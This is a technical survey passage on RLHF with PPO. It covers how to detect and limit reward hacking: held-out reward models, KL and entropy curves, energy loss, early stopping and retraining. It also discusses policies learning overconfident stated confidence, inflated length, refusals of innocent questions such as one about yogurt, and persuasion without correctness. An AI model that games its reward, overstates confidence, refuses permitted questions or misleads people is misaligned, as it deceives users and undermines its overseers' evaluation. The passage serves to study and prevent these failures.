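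The reward model is a sensible starting point for the critic if it uses the policy's tokenizer, since the critic must make a prediction at each of the policy's tokens. InternLM2's comparison favours starting from the reward model over the SFT model, and Zheng and colleagues found no lasting harm from doing so. A coherent reward model would be better still, but only one study has tested this with PPO.

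Pretraining the critic takes less compute than Nikulkov's comparison implies when a developer plans several runs. The responses sampled to measure reward variance already have scores, so the developer can train the critic on them. The KL penalty is zero while the policy equals the reference policy, so one pretrained critic can initialise every run in a search over $\beta$. A new reward model needs a new critic, or at least further training of the old one.

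Before PPO begins, the developer should measure the critic's explained variance on held-out prompts and plot the average advantage at each position in the response. With an accurate critic, that average is close to zero at every position. If it is clearly positive for early tokens and shrinks towards the end, the critic still has the pattern that preceded the collapse in response length.

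## Detecting reward hacking during the PPO run

During PPO, the trained reward model's score rises both when responses improve and when the policy learns to exploit scoring errors. In an example from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), a response that keeps repeating phrases about compliance and transparency scores 7.1 with the trained reward model but −0.9 with the gold reward model. To detect such exploitation during a run, a developer needs at least one measurement that PPO isn't optimising.

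### What to plot

The most informative plot compares the policy's average score under the reward model used in PPO with its average score under a second, held-out reward model. *What Broke & Why* treats divergence between the reward and an independent quality measure as the defining sign of hacking. The second model needs different preference data and preferably a different base model, since otherwise it may share the first one's errors. Subtracting the mean of each model's scores for the starting policy, then dividing by their standard deviation, puts both curves on the same scale.

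Twenty to fifty measurements per run are enough to see a peak. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, scored their policies every 300 steps over 6,000 steps of PPO. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* scored its policies every 10 steps over about 460 steps of online DPO, which applies DPO to fresh pairs of responses from the current policy. If each measurement averages scores over 500 prompts and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of about 0.045, so a drop of 0.05 between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real decline.

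Other curves help explain a change in these two:

- The trained score and the KL penalty, separately. Their sum stays flat if the score rises by 1 while the KL divergence rises by 20 at $\beta = 0.05$.
- Response length, including the share of responses that hit the limit.
- Entropy, the policy's average uncertainty about its next token.
- The spread of scores among several responses to the same prompt.
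- The critic's loss and its explained variance. The loss alone can mislead, because it also falls when all responses start to earn the same reward.

Monitoring KL divergence can fail to detect reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone while barely increasing its KL divergence. Suppose the reward model overrates responses that open with flattery, and the reference policy opens that way 5% of the time. A policy that always opens with flattery, and otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence from the reference of only ln 20, or about 3 nats.

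Entropy can move in either direction when a run goes wrong. *What Broke & Why* describes a collapse in which entropy falls from 0.4 to below 0.05 and the responses become identical. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models to summarise using RLOO with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, and found that the bonus grew in runs that overoptimised and shrank in stable ones. An unusual entropy curve is therefore a reason to read some responses before deciding what is wrong.

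### Telling hacking from other failures

In a hacked run, the reward model score that PPO optimizes usually rises, and the critic predicts it well. Slow learning and a failed critic keep that score from rising as much, while a badly scaled reward upsets the balance between the score and the KL penalty.

| Symptoms | Likely cause | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Trained score up, held-out score down | Reward hacking | Have people or an unrelated judge compare current responses with those from the held-out peak |
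| Trained score up, held-out score flat | Early hacking, or a held-out model that can't rank these responses | Have people label pairs of current responses, and measure both models' accuracy on them |
| Both scores and KL rise slowly | Slow learning | Measure reward variance within each prompt; if it is low, a different reward model may help more than a longer run |
| Both scores flat, KL near zero | Scores too small for β, or too little reward variance | Run briefly with β at a quarter of its value; if KL still doesn't rise, β wasn't the obstacle |
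| KL keeps climbing despite the penalty | Scores too large for β | Compare the score gained per unit of KL with β |
| Trained score falls or swings, explained variance near or below zero | Failed critic | Freeze the policy, train the critic on current responses, then resume |
| Length drops sharply early in the run | Critic errors with λ below 1 | Plot the average advantage at each position in the response |
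| Length climbs, held-out score flat | Reward model favours length | Compare held-out scores for responses of similar length |
| Entropy and score spread near zero | Entropy collapse | Sample 16 responses to a few prompts and count the distinct ones |
| Sudden collapse after a long stable stretch | Learning rate too high late in the run | Restart from the last good checkpoint with a lower rate |

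The KL-penalised objective gives a check for scores that are too large. At the optimal policy, one more unit of KL divergence raises the trained score by exactly β. Suppose the score rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the KL divergence rises from 10 to 12. The policy is gaining 0.25 per unit of KL divergence, so a β of 0.05 is still far too weak to stop the divergence from growing.

The last two rows come from *What Broke & Why*, which describes runs that were stable for about 80 steps and then collapsed because the learning rate stayed at its peak. It recommends lowering the rate gradually. Its list of failures refers to correct answers, so the step counts and entropy thresholds probably come from tasks where a program can check the answer. They may differ with a learned reward.

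### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) began the quantitative account of reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. Most of these runs had no KL penalty.

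The gold reward rose and then fell, and its gain over the starting policy followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are constants fitted to the measurements. $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the KL penalty weight $\beta$. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1}$ and falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}}}$. At that point, $d$ is always $e$ times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there.

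With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.4$, the gain peaks at $d = e^{1.5} = 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20, and falls to zero at $d = e^{2.5} = 12.2$, a KL divergence of about 148.

| KL divergence | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so the stopping point needn't be exact. Stopping at half the best KL divergence loses 5% of the gain and stopping at double loses about 7%, but stopping at four times loses almost 40%.

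With larger reward models, the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell. Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across reward model sizes, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the example, lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak in quality from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gain from 1.79 to 3.09.

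More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the constants changed less regularly with data than with reward model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating 2,000 comparisons for four epochs didn't help, whereas 8,000 different comparisons did. Policy size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

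Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different errors. Random noise in the reward model's scores lowers $\alpha$ but doesn't explain the fall in true reward. They think the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which its scores no longer reflect quality.

A developer can fit the same curve to held-out scores, because $R/d = \alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d$ is a straight line in $\log d$. In the example, exact gains at KL divergences of 4 and 9 would correctly predict a peak at 20, but if the second gain were measured 0.1 too high, the predicted peak would move to 51. The fit also fails near the start of training, where the formula has an infinite slope. The fit is more useful for deciding how often to save checkpoints than for deciding when to stop.

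### Later tests of the curve

The formula also fits results outside PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

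Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing law for preference data. They assume that the gold rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which explains why the square root of the KL divergence is the natural unit. The data set a second limit. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, so it can't identify anything better than the best of those. Together the limits give

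$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to the prompt at hand.

To test this, they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They used best-of-N sampling and also reweighted sampled responses to approximate the KL-penalised optimum. The best gold reward grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for clean labels and about 0.95 for noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well. Under either fit, more data helps slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

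Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the KL budget near $\log(pM)$, but this budget doesn't transfer to PPO. With 4,000 comparisons, it would allow a KL divergence of at most about 8, whereas Wolf and colleagues' PPO policies trained with that much data still earned high gold rewards at 50 to 200. Gao and colleagues had already found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement. The theory also bounds only the best possible gain, so it doesn't predict the fall in gold reward after its peak.

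The claim that policy size hardly matters is less well supported. Çağatan and Akgün found no consistent pattern across policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and concluded that how much KL divergence a policy can use effectively depends on its size. Neither result is conclusive, because Çağatan and Akgün used RLOO and one random seed per setting, while Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

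No published study appears to have fitted these curves to PPO runs that differ only in the reward model's preference loss. The closest evidence comes from other algorithms. In the RLOO experiment by Hong and colleagues, the gold reward stalled under the plain logistic loss but kept rising with the sum-to-zero penalty. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared judges trained on examples to give only a verdict with judges trained with GRPO to reason first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the peak was 961 rating points with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. The judges differed in both training method and output format, so the experiment doesn't isolate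 the effect of the loss, but it shows that the peak depends on more than the judge's accuracy.

### Energy loss inside the policy

All the measures so far use the policy's responses or its probabilities. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for a sign of hacking inside the network instead. Their team overlaps with the one behind InfoRM. They define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Energy loss is the energy entering the policy's final layer minus the energy leaving it:

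$$\Delta E = \|h^{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}\|_1,$$

averaged over the tokens of a response. In PPO runs with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it rose throughout training, mainly because the output of the layer shrank. GPT-4 identified hacked chat responses, with over 95% human agreement, and their energy loss had risen more than that of normal responses.

No fixed level of energy loss can signal reward hacking, because energy loss also rises in responses that aren't hacked and the size of hidden states differs from model to model. A developer would have to read responses from a few checkpoints to learn what level is worrying for a particular policy.

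The support for energy loss as a measure comes from the experiments, because the theorem Miao and colleagues offer adds little. They present the theorem as showing that rising energy loss limits how much a response can depend on its prompt. But the bound grows with the average of $(\Delta E + a)^2$, where $a$ is the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. Since $a$ is therefore the negative of the average energy loss, the bound depends only on how much energy loss varies between prompts, and raising the energy loss by the same amount on every prompt leaves the bound unchanged.

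Their version of PPO, called EPPO, puts energy loss into the reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{SFT}}(x) - \Delta E_{\text{policy}}(x)\big|$$

The SFT model's energy loss for each prompt can be computed once and stored. GPT-4 compared the EPPO policies with policies from PPO with a KL penalty. Each cell gives EPPO's win and loss percentages, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

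| Base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59 / 11 | 46 / 21 | 51 / 20 | 57 / 18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49 / 22 | 56 / 21 | 41 / 26 | 55 / 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 / 26 | 36 / 34 | 41 / 21 | 49 / 21 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59 / 12 | 46 / 23 | 47 / 17 | 51 / 15 |

EPPO won more often than it lost in all 16 comparisons, though only barely for Mistral on harmlessness. It also beat PPO with a length penalty on all four models. With Llama 3 and an InfoRM reward model, PPO with the energy penalty won 46% of helpfulness comparisons against PPO without it and lost 17%. Miao and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty, which makes a weak baseline less likely to explain the results. These results are good evidence for the energy penalty as a training method, but they come from one group and need replication.

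Once energy loss is part of the reward, it no longer gives an independent warning of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes this point about any diagnostic that becomes a penalty or a stopping signal. The problem is much smaller for a stopping signal, because choosing among 20 checkpoints optimises the diagnostic far less than thousands of gradient steps do.

### Stopping early or raising the penalty

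Stopping early is the easiest response, because it needs only saved checkpoints and held-out scores. The developer can stop once the held-out score has been below its best value by more than the sampling error for several measurements in a row, then return to the best checkpoint. The developer should measure that checkpoint's quality again on new prompts, because the highest of many noisy averages is partly due to luck.

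The stopping step from an earlier run isn't a safe guide to when to stop a new one. In *SimHack*, a study of reinforcement learning for coding, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the onset of detectable hacking varied substantially between training recipes, and even between repeats of the same recipe. A run can also deteriorate quickly. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, $d$, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By their formula, a run that peaks at step 200 has lost its whole gain by about step 540. A bounded reward makes the timing less critical. Miao and colleagues propose InfoRM's outlier indicator as another signal for early stopping.

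Raising the KL penalty coefficient β has a similar effect to stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty made the run level off sooner, but the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty raised the trained reward model's score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

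The KL penalty looks more useful in other experiments. At a learning rate of 0.000001, Çağatan and Akgün's RLOO runs stayed stable with a KL penalty but quickly overoptimised at every model size with only an entropy bonus. In Miao and colleagues' PPO runs, win rates fell late in training without a penalty but held up with one. These findings are compatible with Gao's. After a fixed number of steps, the policy trained with a penalty looks better because the run without one has gone past its peak. That advantage disappears when the policies are compared at equal KL divergence.

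The slope check gives a rough idea of how far to raise β. Suppose the trained score grows by 1 for each unit of $d$, close to the linear growth that Gao and colleagues saw at high KL divergence. The score gained per unit of KL divergence is then $1/(2d)$, and the policy settles where this equals β. A β of 0.05 lets the policy reach a KL divergence of 100, where the gold reward in the earlier example has lost more than half of its peak gain. A β of 0.11 stops it near a KL divergence of 20, where the gold reward peaks. Doubling β cuts the final KL divergence to a quarter.

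Raising β means repeating part of the run, because restarting from a checkpoint before the held-out peak is safer than continuing from a hacked policy, whose outputs may no longer be varied enough for it to recover.

### Relabelling responses and retraining the reward model

Stopping early and raising β limit the damage from a flawed reward model without correcting it. Correcting it takes new comparisons between responses from the current policy. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If $k$ rounds of PPO each cover a distance $d/k$ with a fresh reward model, and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

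$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\log k).$$

In the example, four rounds would quadruple the best gain, from 1.79 to 7.2. The formula sets no limit on $k$, so it must fail at some point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds directly with PPO, running four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds. The policy was Pythia-410M, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The KL penalty was negligible because, with a β of 0.0001, it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward at a KL divergence of 200.

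After one round, the gold reward collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive in that range with every method of combining the data, as long as the policy restarted from the SFT model each round. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Training it on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also gave clearly better results than the first round, which used the same amount of data, so the benefit comes partly from labelling the current policy's responses. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

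Results also depended on the starting policy. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, did worst. That policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. This isn't quite a fair test of the formula, because each round ran for 6,000 steps and went past its peak, but it shows that a new reward model may not rescue a policy that has already learned to hack the old one. Runs that started partway between the old starting point and the latest policy recovered gradually, except for the most damaged seeds.

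When the models had 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models from successive rounds, or averaging their scores, did no better than using the latest one. With 160 million, averaging the scores came close to pooling the data. Pooling is simpler, but reward model training takes longer as the data accumulate. Collecting new labels and running PPO in full every round take more resources than the longer training.

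A cheaper method is to retrain the reward model on existing labels. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) paused PPO and searched about 75,000 existing comparisons for the 2,000 whose responses were closest in style to the policy's own. They retrained the reward model on those 2,000, then resumed PPO. The policy was GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 1,000 comparisons per test.

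After two rounds, policies trained with the four ways of selecting comparisons won 53% to 59% of the time against ordinary PPO with a reward model trained on 2,000 random comparisons, but they also had an extra round of training. Against PPO with a reward model trained on all 75,000 comparisons, two of the four won 55% of the time and the other two won 41%. The two that won 55% had won only 36% and 37% after the first round, a jump so large that it suggests the results are unstable.

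The time saving comes from training on fewer prompts. Each round of PPO took 1.5 hours for 2,000 prompts and the full run took 56 hours for 75,000, about the same time per prompt. Selecting old comparisons is worth trying when new labels are unaffordable, but it can't correct scoring errors on kinds of responses that the old data don't contain.

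## Comparing how the trained policies behave

Two policies can earn the same held-out score but behave differently. One may overstate its confidence, write answers twice as long, refuse harmless questions or argue persuasively for wrong answers. Any of these behaviours can raise a reward model's score, so PPO can strengthen it, and the win rate may not reveal it or may rise because of it. The right remedy depends on the source of the behaviour. If the preference data favour it, a reward model trained on the same data with a new loss will probably favour it too.

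### Stated confidence

A policy's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration of the reward model instead concerns its score gaps. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from RewardBench, added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and appended a random number to each response as its stated confidence. Between two copies of the same response, reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher number, whether annotators had chosen or rejected that response.

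ArmoRM, the gold reward in several experiments described earlier, was one of the models with this bias. If a gold model overrates confidence, its scores can't reveal the same fault in the reward model under test.

The bias probably comes from a gap in the data. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack prompts that ask for a confidence score and responses that give one. The logistic loss therefore never has to fit a comparison in which confidence is unjustified. Their first remedy, PPO-M, adds those comparisons and keeps the logistic loss:

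1. Take preference pairs in which the chosen response is clearly better, and add the instruction to state confidence.
2. Make two copies of each response, one with a random high number and one with a random low number.
3. Fine-tune an existing reward model to prefer the high-confidence copy of the chosen response and the low-confidence copy of the rejected one.
4. Run PPO with the new reward model, and ask for confidence in some of the prompts.

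With $h$ and $l$ for high and low confidence, the loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big).$$

If responses of a certain kind are chosen with probability $q$, the optimal reward gap between their high- and low-confidence copies is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The reward model therefore favours high confidence whenever $q$ exceeds one half, but the loss does not train it to favour a stated confidence equal to $q$. A chosen response can also be wrong, since annotators only judged it better than the alternative.

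The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO:

1. Remove the confidence statement from the response and score what remains. Call this score $\hat r$.
2. Update a running average $\Delta$ of these scores, with a weight of 0.1 on the latest batch.
3. Rescale the stated confidence to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and give PPO the reward

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5) = \Delta + 2s(\hat r-\Delta).$$

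In the second form, stated confidence works like the stake in a bet that the response is better than average. If the average is 1, a response given with full confidence earns 3 if it scores 2 and −1 if it scores 0. With zero confidence, it earns 1 either way. The expected reward is always highest at either full or zero confidence, so PPO-C, like PPO-M, doesn't reward the model for honestly stating 70%. A penalty on the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome would reward that honesty.

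PPO-C also depends on the arbitrary offsets between prompts. If a reward model scores every response to coding questions 4 points too high, all of those responses score above the running average, and PPO-C rewards full confidence on each one. PPO-M avoids this problem because it only compares copies of the same response.

### What the two remedies achieved

Leng and colleagues ran PPO on SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with about 20,000 prompts. In all but the ordinary PPO runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for the model to state its confidence. They tested the policies on six question sets. The table shows the policies' average results when answering without reasoning first. The last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy. This sum equals the average stated confidence if a policy is overconfident at every confidence level, and is an upper limit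 on that average otherwise.

| Model and training | Calibration error | Accuracy | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SFT | 42.6 | 51.5% | 94% |
| PPO | 41.1 | 54.1% | 95% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, same reward model | 45.9 | 53.8% | 100% |
| PPO-M | 37.5 | 54.4% | 92% |
| PPO-C | 33.4 | 53.6% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 39.6 | 55.2% | 95% |
| PPO | 40.1 | 55.7% | 96% |
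| PPO with confidence prompts, same reward model | 41.1 | 55.4% | 97% |
| PPO-M | 32.7 | 55.7% | 88% |
| PPO-C | 35.3 | 55.1% | 90% |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes stated confidence less calibrated, but their results support this only weakly. Mistral's average calibration error rose by half a point, while Llama's error fell in 9 of 12 tests (six question sets, each with and without reasoning). When Llama answered without reasoning, its accuracy rose by more than its confidence did.

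The damage is much clearer when the PPO prompts ask for confidence and the reward model stays the same. Llama then claimed near-certainty on almost everything. On GSM8K its accuracy was 10.5% and its calibration error was 89.5 points, the error it would have if it claimed full confidence in every answer. The difference makes sense, because a reward model's bias toward statements of confidence has little effect until the policy starts making them.

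Both remedies reduced the error and lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points compared with ordinary PPO. General ability also changed little. Llama scored 8.00 on MT-Bench after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

Much of this improvement may come from the policy stating lower confidence on all its answers. AUC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Mistral after PPO-M had a calibration error of 1.1 points but an AUC of 0.51. It was right 88.8% of the time and apparently stated about that much confidence on every question. Its AUC for direct answers was below the SFT model's on five of the six sets. PPO-M did better with reasoning. On GSM8K, Mistral's AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.53 for the SFT model,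 and its calibration error was 33.8 points, compared with 41.2.

Comparing policies requires measuring their average stated confidence, calibration error and AUC on questions with known answers. Before PPO, a developer can use the reward model to score a few hundred responses twice, once with a stated confidence of 2 and once with 9. If the version with 9 scores higher as often on wrong answers as on right ones, PPO will probably teach the policy to say 9.

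### Does rewarding agreement damage calibration?

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, might also affect a model's confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a hand-written reward instead of a reward model. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty.

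On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error was 9.7 points for the original model, 9.9 after neutral fine-tuning on correct answers and 10.3 after sycophantic training. The difference between the sycophantic and original models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment does not show the hypothesized "collapse". Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, since it had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training began.

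The experiment measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, not the confidence it stated in words. A policy could learn to sound certain while those probabilities hardly changed. The experiment provides little evidence about PPO with a learned reward and none about the preference loss.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of PPO's improvement comes just from longer output. They trained Llama-7B policies on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic dialogue preferences). All the reward models used the Bradley-Terry loss.

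To separate length from other changes, they grouped responses into 20-token length buckets and compared scores before and after PPO within each bucket. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only reaching a target length. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, as judged by a panel of simulated annotators.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
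| Share of the score gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% is a rough estimate because PPO lengthened the WebGPT responses so much that few length buckets held responses from both policies. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the two policies' response lengths overlapped more, the share was 15%.

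The length formula matched the reward model on all three datasets, but this doesn't show that the judges only preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, policies trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%, so PPO changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steers the policy away from padding and towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

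The preference data favor longer responses only slightly. The preferred response was the longer one 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with response length within sets of eight responses to the same prompt.

A weak preference can produce a strong correlation if the reward model has learned little else, and this one predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices. PPO can then magnify the weak preference. If a perfectly calibrated reward model had learned only that people prefer the longer of two responses 55.7% of the time, it would score the longer response 0.23 higher. At the $\beta$ of 0.04 used in these runs, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer response by about 300.

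Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap within individual pairs during reward model training and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. When the model was confident, it usually scored the longer response higher, even when that was the wrong choice. A small set of easy pairs may therefore account for most of what the reward model learns.

### Changing the data or the loss to control length

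The next results isolate the effect of the data because the loss stayed the same. One intervention discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every length difference. Another added pairs in which a response to the given prompt is preferred over a good response to a different prompt. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy, followed by its correlation with length.

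| Preference data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing worked best on Stack, where the resulting PPO policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On WebGPT, balancing produced a reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so the imbalance can't be the only cause there. Adding mismatched pairs never lowered accuracy, and on WebGPT it cut the average PPO output from 230 to 139 tokens with almost no loss in quality (a 49% win rate against ordinary PPO).

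Changes to PPO itself were less useful. Tripling the KL coefficient shortened WebGPT responses to 120 tokens, but the resulting policies lost to ordinary PPO on all three datasets, with win rates of 43% to 45%. An explicit length penalty stopped the score from rising on two of the datasets. Standardising the rewards shortened WebGPT responses to 128 tokens with a win rate of 49%, but did worse on the other two datasets.

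ODIN, a reward model from 2024, changes the loss instead. Two output heads share one language model, and the usual preference loss applies to the sum of their scores. Extra loss terms push one head to correlate with response length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other. In experiments with PPO and with ReMax, an algorithm without a critic, this removed nearly all of the reward's correlation with length and gave better policies at a given length.

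ODIN can do this with the original data only because its developers identified length as the unwanted feature in advance. It may also remove some reward that longer responses deserve, since complete answers are often longer than incomplete ones. Later work, such as the sum-to-zero penalty under RLOO, has produced shorter responses without putting length in the loss. The RL algorithm also affects length. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the REINFORCE policy produced longer responses than the PPO policy trained with the same reward model.

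Average length alone is a poor way to compare two policies, because some questions deserve longer answers. It is fairer to repeat the bucket analysis with a held-out judge, or to train each policy at several values of $\beta$ and plot quality against length. One policy is better if its curve lies above the other's at the lengths a developer would accept.

### Refusing innocent questions

A reward model for harmlessness can teach a policy to refuse too much. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports a clear case of this in Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO to balance several goals. Each prompt stated how much weight to give harmlessness and helpfulness, and the reward combined two reward models' scores in those proportions. Both reward models were small GPT-2 models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

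When harmlessness had most of the weight, policies refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, but a held-out harmlessness model scored them negatively. Every training method in the comparison had this problem, so the new method wasn't responsible.

The weights determine when a refusal gets a higher reward than an ordinary answer. Suppose a refusal gains 2 points of harmlessness over an ordinary answer and loses 3 points of helpfulness. With a weight of $w$ on harmlessness and $1-w$ on helpfulness, the refusal has the higher reward when $2w > 3(1-w)$, or $w > 0.6$. If the harmlessness model correctly gave no bonus for refusing the yogurt question, no weight below 1 would favour the refusal.

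Lee and colleagues report that the problem didn't arise on another dataset, BeaverTails, whose prompts they describe as genuinely harmful and best answered with a refusal. The harmlessness reward model was the same for both datasets, so the error depends on the prompts given to the policy. However, not all BeaverTails prompts are clearly harmful. One of the paper's examples asks which animals a person can hunt for fun, and the policy refuses to answer at full harmlessness weight, although hunting is often legal.

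The refusals of innocent prompts probably come from the preference data. If nearly all the harmlessness comparisons concern dangerous requests, annotators usually prefer the refusal, and the reward model has few examples in which a refusal should lose. Reward models trained on those examples with logistic, hinge or squared loss would all learn to favor refusals. Lee and colleagues didn't vary the loss or retrain the reward model, so this remains an inference. The natural fix is to add innocent prompts on which annotators prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, including prompts with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

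The paper gives no refusal rates. A developer needs the rate on harmful requests, where refusing is right, and also the rate on innocent questions, because a policy that refuses everything looks perfect on harmful requests alone. Before running PPO, a developer can quickly check the reward model by having it score a stock refusal and an ordinary answer to each of a hundred innocent questions. The ordinary answer should almost always score higher.

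### Answers that persuade without being right

The most serious version of these problems would be a policy that gets better at convincing people without getting better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported exactly this under PPO. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who tested reward model accuracy.)

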